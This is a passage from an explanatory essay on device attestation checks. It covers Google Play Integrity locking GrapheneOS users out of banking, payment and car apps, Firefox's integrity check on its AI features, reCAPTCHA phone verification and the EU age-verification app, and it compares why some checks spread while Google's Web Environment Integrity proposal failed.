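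Even a few apps can cause serious trouble by rejecting an operating system. In *it might actually be over*, GrapheneOS says that many Uber and Lyft drivers suddenly had to stop using its system when those companies banned it, though Uber seems to have relented. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that Volkswagen told customers the app that controls functions of their cars doesn't support GrapheneOS. GrapheneOS users also can't pay in shops with Google Wallet. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that other payment apps work in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but that North America, home to about 35% of GrapheneOS's users, has few options.

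In the Netherlands, customers of ASN Bank report that its app still shows their accounts on GrapheneOS but sometimes blocks Wero, a European payment system. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) found no public announcement from the bank. In replies that customers posted, ASN said that alternative operating systems skip or replace Android's built-in protections, so it couldn't guarantee safe payments. The problem will matter more if Wero fully replaces iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027 as planned.

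GrapheneOS disputes that security is the real reason for such blocks. When its users had trouble logging into the finance app Revolut in August 2026, GrapheneOS pointed out that Revolut still supported Android 9, released in 2018. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports the project's claim that Revolut was really enforcing Google's licensing. The Android 9 comparison shows that a certified phone may be badly out of date, but not why Revolut chose its policy.

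### Firefox's AI features

Mozilla opposed WEI on principle, so its use of Play Integrity surprised some of its supporters. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on the check a few months after it went live in Firefox 149 for Android. Firefox requests a token from Google and sends it to a Mozilla server that handles requests for AI features. *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026) notes that people with uncertified phones can still install the browser and visit websites, but might lose some of those features.

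Mozilla said the check is meant to stop bots from misusing expensive servers, in a reply to a removal request quoted in *Mozilla Added Google Play Integrity to Firefox for Android*. The check applies only to people without a Mozilla account. This is a much narrower use than WEI, because Mozilla is protecting its own service and isn't helping other websites reject visitors. But people with GrapheneOS have to log in to use the AI features, which people with certified phones can use without an account.

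A Firefox user called linear asked for a way to turn the check off, because the result could help fingerprint a device. Another user wondered whether only Mozilla received the information. Google receives the evidence and uses it to make the verdict.

### Scanning a code with an approved phone

In April 2026, Google launched Fraud Defense, a larger product that includes reCAPTCHA. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says that its fraud intelligence protects more than 14 million domains and that existing customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically. It offers websites a new test for suspicious visitors, which Google calls reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification:

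1. The website shows a QR code on the visitor's computer.
2. The visitor scans it with a phone.
3. The phone carries out the verification in its trusted execution environment, and on Android the visitor presses a button to confirm.

Google Cloud says that software and paid workers can sometimes beat visual and audio puzzles, and that involving a phone makes large-scale attacks harder. Google is testing another replacement for puzzles, a check in which people wave at a webcam, but McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that testers fooled it with a stock image of a person waving.

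An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, background software that Google supplies with certified phones. iPhones can take part through a small Apple app. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) warned in May that a phone running GrapheneOS would fail by default, because GrapheneOS doesn't come with Play Services. A desktop user without a smartphone couldn't scan the code either.

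Critics then compared the check directly with WEI. Doctorow (2026), writing for EFF in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, argues that the check will make it easier for services to block people who use independent versions of Android or modify Google's version. Kushnir (2026), whose company sells a competing CAPTCHA, makes a similar argument in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*.

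So far, Google has released the check in a more limited form than these criticisms suggest. Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies* says that a website needs Google's permission to use QR codes and that visual puzzles are the default. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the QR code as a preview feature from 24 July. An early version of Google's support page said people must use a compatible phone and mentioned no alternative. Google later added a note that anyone who couldn't complete the check could choose a visual or audio puzzle. This answers the complaint that people have no alternative, at least for now. But Google recommends the phone check because bots can beat those puzzles, so a website with a serious bot problem would have reason to want them removed.

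It is also unclear how well the check hides the phone's identity. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, also a competitor's account, says that Google's public documents don't fully explain which signals the company collects from the device or how long it keeps them.

### The EU's age-verification app

The EU is developing an app that lets people prove they are over a certain age without revealing their name or exact date of birth. It is a reference version, which organisations should customise before publishing their own, according to ageverification.dev.

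In July 2025, critics noticed that the project planned to check phones with Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, App Attest. On the project's discussion pages, a user called TheLastProject urged it to abandon the plan, which would deepen Europe's dependence on American technology companies. The app was designed to hide people's identity from websites, but *EU age verification app to ban any Android system not licensed* says they would need to download it from Google's store, and therefore need a Google account.

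The app's developer, Scytales, replied that its checks wouldn't depend on Google or Apple, according to Biometric Update. PPC Land reports that the maintainers recommended that apps meet a general security standard and described Play Integrity as only one possible way to do so.

The maintainers have been firmer about hardware. One of them confirmed that hardware-bound attestation is mandatory, according to Linuxiac's Bobby Borisov, whom Tsai quotes. The phone must keep the credential's key in protected hardware, such as an Android phone's trusted execution environment or an iPhone's Secure Enclave, so that nobody can copy the credential to another device. The two replies are compatible, since an app could require a hardware key without checking that Google approves the operating system. Each organisation that publishes a version of the app may therefore decide whether GrapheneOS users can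 prove their age.

The EU's Digital Identity Wallet, a separate app for official documents, has caused a similar dispute. Consumer Rights Wiki says that the wallet's Android version enforces Play Integrity, and that users asked the developers in February 2025 to remove the requirement.

### How the checks compare

| Check | What it shows | Who may learn which device it is | Who can't pass | Who chose to use it | Reaction |
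|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's tokens | Apple has approved the device and account | Apple | Anyone without an Apple device and account | Apple, then each website or its CAPTCHA provider | Little protest in 2022 |
| Play Integrity | Google's verdict on the phone and app | Google, and often the app's developer through a login | People with uncertified systems, if the app requires certification | Each app's developer | Repeated complaints from affected users |
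| Firefox's AI check | The same | Google | The same, but they can log in instead | Mozilla | Criticism from free-software and privacy communities |
| reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification | A person used a compatible phone | Probably Google | People without a compatible phone, but they can solve a puzzle | Google, then each website | Strong criticism from EFF, technology writers and competitors |
| EU age app | The holder is old enough and the key is in protected hardware | Depends on each version's device check | People without suitable hardware, and possibly those with alternative systems | The EU project, then each publisher | Objections on the project's own pages |

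These reactions come from campaigners, developers, competitors and people whose phones had failed, so they don't measure public opinion. The muted reaction to Apple's tokens is especially hard to interpret. Most owners probably don't know the feature exists, and the criticisms by Rescorla and Mozilla came later, in 2023 and 2026. GrapheneOS now says that Apple and Google are both using hardware checks to lock out competitors.

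### Which explanation fits?

**Gradual introduction.** Other checks were further along than WEI when people objected to them. WEI was still a prototype, while Firefox's check had been in released versions for months, and Android Authority reports that Google had been preparing its phone check since October 2025, seven months before the protest. This mattered more than a quiet introduction, which can't have been enough to save a check, because hardly anyone noticed WEI in its first two months either. Play Integrity can also spread without many developers deliberately choosing it. MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps that call it do so only through ready-made libraries, such as Firebase and reCAPTCHA.

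**Convenience.** Convenience for developers explains more of the spread than convenience for users, since developers choose whether to add a check. MacDonald and Herwig cite Google's suggestion that apps using Play Integrity's features have 80% less unauthorised use. When Apple announced that App Attest was coming to the Mac, the developer Simon B. Støvring welcomed it as a way to protect the servers behind his app's AI and sharing features. For users, the benefits vary. Apple's tokens spare people a CAPTCHA, which probably helps explain why so few objected, but scanning a QR code takes more effort than clicking a box, and Play Integrity offers most people no visible benefit.

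Google's market share alone can't explain why WEI failed and Play Integrity spread, because Google was behind both. A large market share does make it easier for developers to exclude people. If almost all of a bank's Android customers have certified phones, the bank loses very few by rejecting the rest. The European Payments Initiative, which runs Wero, told a customer that it was focusing on the most widely used platforms and accepted that this might exclude people who preferred others.

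Whether competitors had a say mattered more. WEI needed support from Chromium's engineers and rival browser makers. A bank can add Play Integrity to its own app without anyone else's approval, even if GrapheneOS objects.

No law seems to have forced Apple, Mozilla or Google to introduce these checks. Banking is heavily regulated, yet about 90% of the banking apps in MacDonald and Herwig's sample used neither Play Integrity nor SafetyNet. The law matters more for the EU app. If a country required websites to check ages and the app became the usual way to do it, people couldn't avoid its hardware requirement by switching websites.

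People without Apple's tokens can solve a CAPTCHA instead, which reduced the harm and probably the protest. But Firefox and reCAPTCHA also offer alternatives, and both drew criticism, while Play Integrity has spread in apps that offer none. WEI's designers had promised an alternative too, but critics didn't expect websites to keep offering it.

There are too few cases to separate these causes completely. The best explanation is probably that the successful checks needed fewer people's consent and affected fewer people at once. Each bank or carmaker that adopts Play Integrity upsets a small group of its own customers. WEI threatened all of these people at once, across the whole web, and gave rival browser makers a reason to oppose it too.

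### Is hiding identity enough?

The EU app shows most clearly why good anonymity doesn't protect everyone's privacy. Suppose a website accepts either the app or a passport scan. Someone with an approved phone can prove their age without giving a name. But if the app rejects GrapheneOS, someone who installed that operating system to protect their privacy has to send the passport scan.

Anonymity is also one reason for the hardware requirement. An adult could publish a copy of an anonymous credential for thousands of children to use, and nobody could trace it. Keeping the key in hardware makes copying difficult, but it can't stop an adult from unlocking their phone and handing it to a child. GrapheneOS argues that attestation doesn't really help this app verify age, and has asked the project to drop it or use a system that Google doesn't control.

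Even without hardware protection, the anonymous rate limits described earlier would make a copied credential much less useful, though a child could still use it occasionally. Neowin reports that critics also pointed the developers to Yivi, an existing Dutch identity app.

### Accepting other operating systems

Android phones can produce a hardware attestation without Play Integrity. In *Use Android Hardware Attestation instead of Google Play Integrity API* (celenity), a Firefox user asked Mozilla to switch to this method, and a Mozilla developer passed the suggestion on to the team responsible.

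A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* describes how this works. The phone sends its attestation to the service's own server, which can check that:

- the phone's startup protections are on and its bootloader is locked
- its security updates are recent enough
- the app has the expected name and its developer's signature

Google doesn't see the individual checks. To accept GrapheneOS, the service would also add the GrapheneOS developers' signing key to its list of trusted keys.

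In a letter quoted by the Chinese report on ASN Bank, the European Payments Initiative said it preferred Play Integrity because hardware attestation can show that a key is in protected hardware, but not that the app and operating system are intact. The checks that A-SIT Plus describes cover much of that gap. However, they rely on the operating system to correctly identify the app requesting attestation, so the service has to decide which operating systems to trust.

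For the same reason, a service can't safely accept every operating system with a valid hardware attestation. A cheat could build a system that reports false information about the app, install it, and lock the bootloader. The service would have to keep a list of approved systems, which could include GrapheneOS but would probably leave out systems that people had compiled themselves. Small services might not bother to maintain one when Google offers to decide for them.

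Others want to go further. One commenter on the Firefox request considers any remote attestation of consumer devices unethical. In *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, Holwerda (2026) proposes a law requiring government identity services, payment systems and popular messaging platforms to publish interfaces that anyone can use to build an app. People could then write their own banking apps, but a bank could still reject their phones unless the law also limited device checks.
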